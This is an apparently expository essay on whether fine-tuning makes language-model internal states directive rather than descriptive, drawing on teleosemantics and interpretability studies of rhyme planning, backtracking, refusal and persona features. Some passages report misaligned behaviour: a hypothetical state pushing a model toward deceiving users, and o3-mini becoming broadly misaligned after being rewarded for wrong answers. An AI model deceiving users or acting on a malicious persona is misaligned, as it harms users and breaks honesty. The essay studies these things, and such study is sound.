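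On another reading, different states must also be able to cause the same movement for different purposes. This reading handles the bacterium better, but it excludes an animal's system for returning to its birthplace, because that system's movements always serve the same function. Zina Ward thinks such a system could well contain a directive representation, if one state can make the animal swim or fly home depending on the circumstances.

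Shea reads Price as requiring that a directive was selected to produce an outcome through a range of behaviours, which is close to Zina Ward's test. He rejects this requirement because it would exclude many motor commands, and a command that always produces the same movement can still be important in explaining how an animal succeeds. His objection also applies to Zina Ward's test, but she accepts that, under her test, many states that neuroscientists now describe as commands would no longer count as representations.

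Imogen Dickie sets a stricter condition for directive content, that the behaviour stops once the system detects that its goal has been met. In later work, Millikan used a similar condition to separate pure directives from pushmi-pullyu representations. Shea replies that this would require a second, descriptive representation of the same condition and a way to compare the two. Many simple systems lack these, even when the state's effect on the world clearly explains their success. Comparing a goal with the current situation, as a thermostat does, is one sophisticated way to use a directive. Shea's definitions correctly classify the two states involved, but he sees no reason to require the comparison.

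### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets are a good test case in language models because the model has to write several words before it reaches the rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the intervention changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

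Claude 3.5 Haiku is a fine-tuned model, so a result about it cannot show whether such a state exists before fine-tuning. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version of the experiment on 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tested both base and instruction-tuned versions, except for the largest Qwen model, which had no public base version.

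They collected 105 opening lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they took the difference between the average activations for the two sounds at one token near the end of the first line. They multiplied this difference by 1.5, added it at that token in new poems, and let the model write the second line without further intervention. In one example, the first line ended in "wing", and Gemma 2 9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines diverge at the third word, well before the rhyme.

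Steering might change a line without making its words lead to the new rhyme. To check this, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the model could recover the rhyme sound only from the remaining words of the second, as "Bathed in a golden" suggests "light". All the models recovered the original sound of ordinary lines more often than chance, and they recovered the new sound of steered lines about as often.

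The same method worked for questions. Steering a model from "elephant" towards "whale" at the question mark made it write "a" more often than "an", even though the article comes before the noun.

These effects appeared in base models too. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions. In two of the weakest base models, steering produced the intended rhyme much less often than the model rhymed without steering.

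### Conflicting results

Three other studies found less planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found clear planning over very short distances in instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" are active in the 14-billion-parameter model and cause it to write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, the researchers weakened the features for the old rhyme and strengthened those for a new one. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it, but the new words did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

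In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for a rhyme plan at the line break in four small base models and found none.

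| Study | Models | Does an early intervention change the rhyme? | Do the words in between lead to the new rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, most in base and tuned versions | Yes | Yes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tuned | In the 8B and 14B models | No better than the original words |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, tuned, one couplet | No | Not applicable |
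| Jacopin | Four base models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | No | Not applicable |

Some of the conflict comes from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In the strongest experiment, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. If small models get the rhyme directly from the last word, replacing the activations at the line break should have little effect.

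The tests of the intermediate words also differ. When Hanna and Ameisen compared the two sets of words, they kept steering towards the new rhyme and left the first line in the prompt. Both gave the model information about which sound to use, which could hide the contribution of the words. Maar and colleagues removed both sources, so their evidence is more direct, although the planning in many couplets may still cover only a short final phrase such as "in the night".

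Jacopin's experiments also happened to produce a good example of a trigger. He searched for features that promote particular words, then added one at the line break. In 703 of 720 samples, the model began the new line with the word that feature promotes and left the rhyme, several words later, unchanged. The feature causes one behaviour, writing its word immediately, even where that word doesn't help with the rhyme.

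The state that Maar and colleagues steered behaves differently. The same vector led to the new rhyme after many different first lines, and the model reached it through different words each time. Changing which sound the vector represents changes the rhyme. The state therefore seems to pass Zina Ward's test, provided that different wordings count as different behaviours. A harder test would avoid this difficulty. Researchers could force an awkward word into the middle of the line, or forbid "light", and see whether the steered model still reaches "night".

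It is less clear whether a model detects that it has made the rhyme. In Qwen3, Hanna and Ameisen found that features for the end of a line become active after the rhyming word and make the model stop. But these features might respond to the line's length or grammar rather than to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues saw some models write a suitable rhyming word before the line would naturally end. It would be informative to know whether the rhyme state fades at that point or persists until the model rhymes again.

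### Directive states before fine-tuning

The effect occurs in base models, so by Zina Ward's test, directive representations can exist before any fine-tuning. Her test concerns what a state can cause, and a base model's rhyme state can cause a line to end in "-ight" by various routes.

Shea's definitions give a different answer because they depend on why training preserved the state. In pretraining, a model predicts each token of a poem that someone else has written, and then receives the real token, whatever it predicted. Suppose the first line ends in "height". A state that marks the sound "-ight" improves the model's predictions because the poet probably ended the next line with that sound and chose earlier words to suit it. The model's output played no part in making the poem rhyme, so by Shea's definitions the state is a description of how the poem continues.

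The effect on the words in between is consistent with this. A reader who expects a line to end in "light" will also find "golden" more likely earlier in the line, without trying to make the line end that way. When the base model generates text, its predictions become the poem, so an accurate prediction of the rhyme becomes self-fulfilling.

The state may still be directive in a narrower sense. Pretraining stabilises the task of predicting text, and the rhyme state helps the model assign a high probability to "light" or "night" at the end of the line. This would make it a pushmi-pullyu representation, like the hen's call. It would describe a poem whose next line ends in "-ight" and direct the model to predict accordingly. But on this view it directs only the model's predictions, and nothing in pretraining gives it the function of making a poem rhyme.

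Hanna and Ameisen mention a related idea from earlier work, that pretraining puts less pressure on a model to learn to plan because the training text always supplies the correct next token, so the model never has to continue from a badly planned one. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure. It could also give a state like this one a new function.

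A study of code generation provides some evidence on what fine-tuning adds, although it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Nainani and colleagues examined programming tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B solved correctly. In one, the model had to sort pairs of values by their second element. After "sorted(marks", a feature for the number 1 was already active, although the program needs that number only several tokens later, to select the second element. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket at once and the program failed its tests. The base model also planned in such tasks, but less effectively, while it still solved the tasks that needed no planning. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refined planning that was already there. Their criteria, like Zina Ward's, are causal, so the result shows that fine-tuning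 improved the mechanism but not whether it changed what the mechanism is for.

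## Whether a reused descriptive representation can become directive

The same internal state can describe something in one role and direct behaviour in another. Suppose a rat learns that a light comes on just before food arrives. A brain cell that responds to the light describes something in the rat's surroundings. If the rat later discovers that pressing a lever turns on the light, its brain could use the same cell as a goal, activating it while the light is still off and keeping the rat pressing until the light comes on.

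Shea gives a more detailed example using place cells, cells in a rat's hippocampus that each fire at a particular location. A rat can plan a route by activating these cells in sequence before it sets off. Shea supposes that the rat might then follow the route by activating the cell for the next location as a target, while some mechanism computes the difference between that cell's activity and the activity of the cell for the current location. If the rat moves so as to reduce the difference, it reaches the next location, and the process repeats. A place cell then means "I am at this location" when the rat's surroundings activate it, and "move to this location" when it is active as a target.

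Shea also discusses SINBAD, a network model by the philosopher Dan Ryder. Its cells learn to respond to different kinds of things, and cells that are often active together come to activate each other. For example, the cell for turning the left-hand tap might come to activate the cell for hot water, which amounts to a prediction. The connections run both ways, so the network can also work in reverse. With no input, the cell for hot water serves as a target, and the other cells settle into the activity that would bring about hot water. This activates the cell for turning the tap, which now works as an instruction.

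In the rat and in SINBAD, a cell switches between two roles from moment to moment, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's weights permanently. For a reused state to become directive on Shea's and Millikan's accounts, training must also have preserved the state, or its connections, because of the state's new effect on behaviour.

### New consumers for old states

Fine-tuning could change only the weights downstream of a representation. Chen and colleagues came close to this when they trained only a new output layer for the Llama 2 base model, which was enough to stop its harmful answers. The weights that produce the model's internal states still come entirely from pretraining, and only the layer that uses those states is new.

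For Millikan, a state has directive content when its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it. If training keeps a connection because it leads to refusals, the state can acquire the function of producing refusals, even though nothing upstream has changed. Karen Neander's version of teleosemantics instead bases content on what the mechanism that produces the state has the function of responding to. If that mechanism developed to respond to dangerous requests, the state still describes danger, and only the mechanism that reads it has a new function. However, Neander developed her theory for perception, so it may not be a good guide to directives.

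The two theories are harder to apply when developers fine-tune all of a model's weights, as they usually do. Training could then have changed the producing mechanism, but may have left it alone because it was useful for the new task, much as natural selection preserves useful old traits. If being preserved in this way is enough for a new function, producers acquire new functions in fine-tuning too.

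Fred Dretske's theory gives a third answer, which Butlin (2022) illustrates in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already enters a certain state when it sees a red pellet. Learning connects this state to pecking because the state correlates with pellets. For Dretske, this recruitment gives the state descriptive content, so the bird now "believes" that there is a red pellet in front of it. Connecting an old state to a new behaviour therefore doesn't show that the state has become directive, even for philosophers who agree that learning determines its content.

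### Reinforcement learning and goals

Butlin argues that reinforcement learning can give a system goals but supervised learning cannot. His main example of supervised learning is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. During training, AlexNet learned to output "panda" in response to patterns of activity that correlate with pandas, much as the bird learned to peck in response to its visual state. But AlexNet does not seem to pursue anything. In supervised learning, the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and the system's output does not affect which input comes next.

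In reinforcement learning, an output can change what the system encounters next, and the reward may come much later. Q-learning, one of the methods Butlin discusses, estimates the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose opening a door gives no reward but leads to a room where the best action has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for opening the door is 2, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so the estimate goes up. The system learns to open the door because of what it can do afterwards. Butlin thinks a system has goals only if its learning is sensitive to this kind of instrumental value.

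On this view, two systems can behave identically even though only one has goals. A network could learn by supervised training to copy every choice of a reinforcement learning system. Butlin would still deny that the copy is an agent, because its training never depended on the outcomes of its own choices. Similarly, DeepSeek R1 may have learned to backtrack because backtracking led to rewards, but a model distilled from R1 learned to do so by imitating R1's text. Butlin also denies that base models are agents, because their predictions during pretraining don't affect the text they receive next.

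Whether preference optimisation meets Butlin's condition depends on the method and on what counts as an output. With PPO, the model writes its own answer, and each token becomes part of its next input. If each token counts as an output, PPO seems to meet the condition, because training can favour a token such as "Wait" for the better answer it leads to. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score and resembles a simpler method that Butlin also considers sufficient for agency.

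If the whole answer counts as one output, the model makes a single choice and then gets a reward. This is like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and Butlin says systems that solve such problems are generally not agents because their choices don't affect later inputs. Training over several conversation turns, or with tools, avoids this objection because each answer affects what the model reads next.

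DPO is closer to supervised learning. The model learns from a fixed set of answers, which don't depend on what it would have written. However, unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO compares whole answers, so the opening of an answer can become more likely because of how the answer ended. DPO therefore uses some information about what choices lead to, but the model never learns from the results of its own choices. By Butlin's criteria, DPO probably doesn't produce goals.

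A representation can still be directive in a system without goals. Butlin attributes goals to whole systems and functions to their parts, and he accepts that supervised learning can give parts functions. But the training signal limits which functions they can have. If a model learned to refuse from demonstrations, a state could have the function of making it write a refusal. We have no reason to say that the state also has the function of keeping anyone safe, because whether anyone was safe did not affect the training. The same is true of reinforcement learning if the reward depends only on the text.

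### Facts, human beliefs and the purposes of users

Fine-tuning might also change what a representation describes without making it directive. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that preference tuning can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. They imagine a model trained with DPO on pairs of answers that judges have compared only for factual accuracy. This training favours internal states that help the model give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on more than patterns in text. If they are right, this kind of fine-tuning gives states a descriptive function, or strengthens one they already had.

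*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) challenges this conclusion, arguing that the features of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects representation towards human beliefs. Suppose the human raters all believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Training then rewards a model for agreeing with them, so a state that tracks their beliefs is more useful than one that tracks the truth. Such a state would still be descriptive, but it would describe people's opinions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, likewise objects that a model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters.

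This objection is weaker for training that uses automatic checks. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what a rater believes, although people wrote the tests. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 post looking back on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that people rely on indirect connections all the time. Most people know about quarks and ancient cities only from what others have told or shown them.

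Evidence also suggests that models can learn more than word statistics from predicting text. Othello-GPT is a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a later experiment in which researchers flipped a piece from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. They caution that ordinary text is much messier than a game with fixed rules. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that resembling the world is not enough for a model's states to represent it.

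*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects the assumption behind much of this dispute, that functions come from training. It proposes that a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a part's function is whatever it contributes to that, even if nobody understands the part. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because of minerals that form tiny plates, and the paper argues that forming these plates was the minerals' function even though the Romans knew nothing about them.

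This would change the conclusion about rhymes in base models. Pretraining gives a rhyme state the function of predicting a poem that someone else wrote. But if a person uses the base model to write poems, the state helps make them rhyme. It then has the function of making poems rhyme, and is plausibly directive, without any fine-tuning. The same weights could therefore contain a directive representation in one product and only a descriptive one in another.

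The paper's main argument is that interpretability researchers usually want to explain how a model performs the tasks people use it for now. That is a good reason to use deployment functions when explaining why a product works or fails, but they are less useful for studying behaviour nobody wanted. Suppose training accidentally produced a state that steadily pushed a model towards deceiving its users. Under an account based on deployment functions, the state would be a malfunction or have no function. Under an account based on training, it could have the function of producing deception if deception earned rewards.

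### A description with a fixed rule

A simpler explanation might cover all these cases. Perhaps each representation still describes what it did before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning adds only a rule for responding to it, such as "if the request is harmful, refuse". We would then not need to call any representation directive.

Shea's account suggests that whether a reused descriptive representation can become directive depends on how rigidly it is linked to action. For example, one visual area represents which way a pattern is moving. If this state led directly to a reaching movement in the same direction, it would be directive as well as descriptive. But people's responses to a moving pattern depend heavily on context, so he considers the state purely descriptive. A rigid link to action is therefore a reason to attribute directive content to the state, because it makes the state more like the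 hen's food call, which is both descriptive and directive.

When the response depends on context, the directive representation is often a separate state later in processing. Shea discusses an experiment in which monkeys judged moving dots by either their colour or their motion, depending on the task. A descriptive state in the monkeys' brains carried information about both properties. Their brains combined this information with the current task and passed the result to a directive state, which drove a choice of left or right.

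This can be reconciled with Zina Ward's test, which excludes states that always produce the same behaviour, if the outcome is fixed but the way of reaching it varies. A state that leads to a refusal in whatever words and format the situation requires is a good candidate for a directive. If it always produces the words "I can't", it is only a trigger. If it leads to a refusal in one task, a warning label in another and a "yes" in a third, it is probably a description that the rest of the model uses as needed.

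Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that theories like Millikan's make every representation partly directive. If so, fine-tuning could change what a base model's representations direct but could not make them directive, since they would already be directive. Shea's distinction between fixed and flexible use is one way to resist this conclusion, because it allows for purely descriptive representations.

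### The backtracking direction

Backtracking is the best test case because it has the clearest evidence of recruitment. A direction from the base model made the distilled model backtrack but did not have this effect on the base model. The direction may represent something like "this reasoning is going wrong", but it isn't certain that the base model used it for anything. If it didn't, the direction was not a representation before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could not have turned a descriptive representation into a directive one.

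If, however, the base model used the direction to predict text by writers who are running into trouble, the result of Millikan's test depends on what the direction's new consumers do with it and why training kept the connection. In distillation, the connection made the model more likely to produce R1's corrections at the points where R1 had made them. The direction could therefore have acquired the directive function of making the model write a correction. Its consumers also succeed only if a correction belongs at that point, so the direction keeps a descriptive content. Like the hen's call, it would both describe and direct, meaning roughly "this is going wrong, so turn back".

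Shea's definitions give a narrower directive. The distilled model was trained on text that R1 had already written, so its predictions could not change where R1 backtracked, and its own backtracking played no part in its success. The model did better by assigning a high probability to "Wait" where R1 had written it next. As with the rhymes, the direction describes how a text continues and directs only the model's predictions.

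Developers may have added to this history of selection by keeping models that backtrack, since those models solve more problems. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention that such design choices can count as a form of selection. But developers choose among whole models, so it is hard to say how much they select for any single direction.

Reinforcement learning could give the direction a broader function. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem with a misleading first step. Four backtrack, and three of these are correct, while only one of the other four is. Because half the answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer a score of 1 and each wrong answer −1, so the answers that backtrack average 0.5 and the others −0.5. Training then strengthens backtracking because it led to correct answers more often. If the direction caused the backtracking, then the direction helps explain the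 model's success through its effect on the text, and by Shea's definition it directs the model to backtrack.

Researchers could test this by repeating the steering experiment on a model trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. A better test would train two copies of the base model this way, one on problems where backtracking improves the answer and the other on equally difficult problems where it makes no difference. If the base model's direction comes to control backtracking only in the first copy, that would be good evidence that it did so because backtracking improved the answers.

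Zina Ward's test is whether the direction can bring about a change of approach in different ways. The existing measurements don't settle this because they mainly count words such as "wait", so the direction might partly be a trigger for those words. An experimenter could block all the usual words for a correction and see whether the steered model still drops its approach and tries another. If it does, the case for calling the direction a directive would be much stronger.

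The direction is also often active when no backtracking follows. This looks more like a description that later layers weigh against other information than a directive that sometimes fails. On this evidence, the direction probably still describes something about the reasoning and may have acquired a narrow directive function.

The table shows the results of the same tests for the other cases. It lists harm recognition and refusal separately because the evidence suggests they depend on different directions.

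| Representation | Millikan: function for its consumers | Shea: how it explains success | Zina Ward: one outcome, many behaviours | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking direction (distilled model) | Probably both kinds of content | Describes how the text continues, directs only predictions | Open, may trigger certain words | Undecided |
| Toxic value vectors after DPO | No new function | The model succeeds when they are less active | Individual vectors look like triggers | Not directive |
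| Harmfulness direction | Possibly both kinds | Descriptive if its effect depends on the task | Open, may only lead to refusal in some tasks | Mostly descriptive |
| Refusal direction | Directive | Directive about the model's answer | Open, may trigger words of refusal | Probably directive |
| Persona features | Descriptive, with an old role in guiding text | Same, unless training rewarded the character's behaviour | Passes, but probably did before fine-tuning | Undecided |

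### Why suppression is not direction

DPO made toxic neurons less active but hardly changed what they promote. If such a neuron described toxic text in the base model, DPO made the model use that description less, which does not make the description directive.

By Shea's definition, a toxic vector does not direct the DPO model to produce insults, because producing them makes the model fail. The vector's inactivity helps the model succeed, but being inactive does not make the vector an instruction to avoid insults.

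The anti-toxic neurons are slightly better candidates because DPO made them more active, which helps the model succeed. But each neuron contributes very little. The combined shift in activations might have the function of keeping text polite, though Zina Ward would also require it to contribute something specific to that outcome. Even if the shift counted as directive, it would be a new pattern across many neurons, and the toxic vectors would be no more directive than before.

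The conclusion about the toxic vectors would be less certain if the model used them to detect and avoid toxic text. An experimenter could test this by activating a toxic neuron in an early layer and checking whether later layers counteract it more strongly in the DPO model than in the original. If they did, that would show that the neuron's activity now serves as a warning. A warning that leads directly to a correction could have some directive content, but none of the experiments on toxicity has shown such a mechanism.

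### Harm recognition and refusal

The evidence on harmful requests resembles Shea's example of the monkeys. Strengthening the harmfulness direction can make a model refuse, and in Zhao and colleagues' experiment it also changed the model's answer about whether a request could cause harm. Information about harm would explain both effects, because the model can use it differently in each task, whereas a single instruction to refuse would not explain the changed answer.

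That experiment covered only two tasks and has not worked equally well in every model. A more demanding test would give the model a job in which harmful text calls for a response other than refusal, such as moderation, where it has to label harmful messages and pass them on. If strengthening the harmfulness direction makes the model apply the label, the direction is working as a description. If the model refuses instead, fine-tuning has probably tied the direction so closely to refusal that it is partly directive. Running the same test on the base model would show whether that tie came from fine-tuning.

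The refusal direction is more plausibly directive. Safety training strengthens whatever makes a model refuse harmful requests, so the direction's effect persisted partly because it produced refusals. This is clearest for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own refusals. But the direction also made the model answer "No" to a question about harm, where there was nothing to refuse, so it may partly be a trigger for negative words.

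Researchers could separate refusing from saying "no" by asking the model, "Should you leave this request unanswered? Reply yes or no." A directive to refuse should make "yes" more likely, while a trigger for negative words should make "no" more likely. They could also tell the model to decline by calling a software tool or writing a blank line. If steering along the direction makes the model decline in whatever way the instructions specify, the direction would pass Zina Ward's test.

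A directive refusal direction may not have started as a descriptive one. In Olmo, it had only a weak precursor in the base model, so fine-tuning seems to have largely built it. Most likely, Olmo's old representation of harm stayed descriptive, and a mostly new directive state came to use it. However, the study that found the weak precursor didn't test this directly. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, the refusal mechanism seems to predate fine-tuning.

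### Persona features

Persona features easily pass Zina Ward's test. Adding the "toxic persona" direction to GPT-4o made it behave like a villain on many topics and in many ways. But a direction for evil also changes what characters say in a base model, so persona features could probably pass the test before fine-tuning. If a base model already follows a rule like "write what this speaker would write", fine-tuning can change the assistant's behaviour by changing the description of the speaker. This is reweighting, and the model still uses the description in the same way.

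Forum research on preferences supports a similar conclusion. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* used a model's choices among 10,000 tasks to estimate how strongly it prefers each one, then trained a probe to predict these estimates from activations. The predictions correlated at 0.82 with the estimates even on new topics. They also tracked preference changes caused by prompts or role-play, such as when the model was told that it hates cheese. The probe may therefore be detecting a description of what the current character likes, though this description could still influence the model's choices and so be directive.

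Training can add a new function if it rewards the character's behaviour. OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. If a persona feature produced those answers, it could have acquired the function of producing them. The training did not reward the feature's other effects, such as malicious replies to unrelated questions, so on Millikan's account they would be side effects, though they may worry safety researchers most.

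Anscombe's distinction between an inventory and a shopping list suggests an experiment to test whether the persona feature has become directive. When the list doesn't match what is in the bag, an inventory should be corrected, whereas with a shopping list it is the contents of the bag that should change. Researchers could take a model that fine-tuning has made malicious, write the first few sentences of its answer in a kind and honest voice, and let it continue. If the feature describes the speaker, its activity should fall as evidence of kindness accumulates. If it is directive, it should stay active and make the answer turn malicious again.

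A description that is slow to change would also stay active for a while. To control for this, the researchers could give the same sentences to a villain in a story and measure how quickly the feature fades there. If the feature persists much longer for the assistant than for the villain, it would be hard to explain as only a description. The reverse result would be weaker evidence, because Shea does not require a directive state to detect whether its condition holds.

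### Directives and intentions

Even a clearly directive representation can be much simpler than an intention. In an interview with the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, the philosopher Iwan Williams lists five typical marks of human intentions, and a directive function is only one of them. People can intend to do things in the distant future, such as retire at 65, as well as in the next second. Their intentions can also be abstract. For example, someone can intend to get a well-paid job without having decided what kind of job or how to find it.

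Another mark of intention is commitment. A person can want cake and also want to lose weight, but an intention settles which to pursue and usually persists unless there is a reason to reconsider. Finally, intentions play a role in planning. Someone who intends to travel next summer has to buy tickets at some point and should not make conflicting plans. Williams thinks a state can have some of these marks and lack others, so saying which it has may be more informative than a plain yes or no.

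The directions in the table show little sign of commitment or planning. The backtracking direction operates over a few sentences, and nobody has shown that it rules out competing courses of action. The refusal direction helps settle whether the model answers, but researchers would have to test whether that decision lasts through later turns and shapes other decisions. A persona feature can influence a whole conversation, but this may only show that the model keeps describing the speaker in the same way. The experiment with the kind opening sentences would also test for commitment, since it measures how long the feature persists despite contrary evidence.

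Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar position about whole models. They argue that language models have internal representations and that training provides the kind of selection teleosemantics requires. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether a model's outputs are stable enough that the best explanation is that they promote goals.

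Systems that act in the world could provide clearer cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models that learn from images, language, body positions and sequences of movements together. They suggest that training preserves some internal states because they help the robot choose actions that change its surroundings in a particular way. Such a state could have the function of getting a cup onto a table, rather than just producing a sentence about it.
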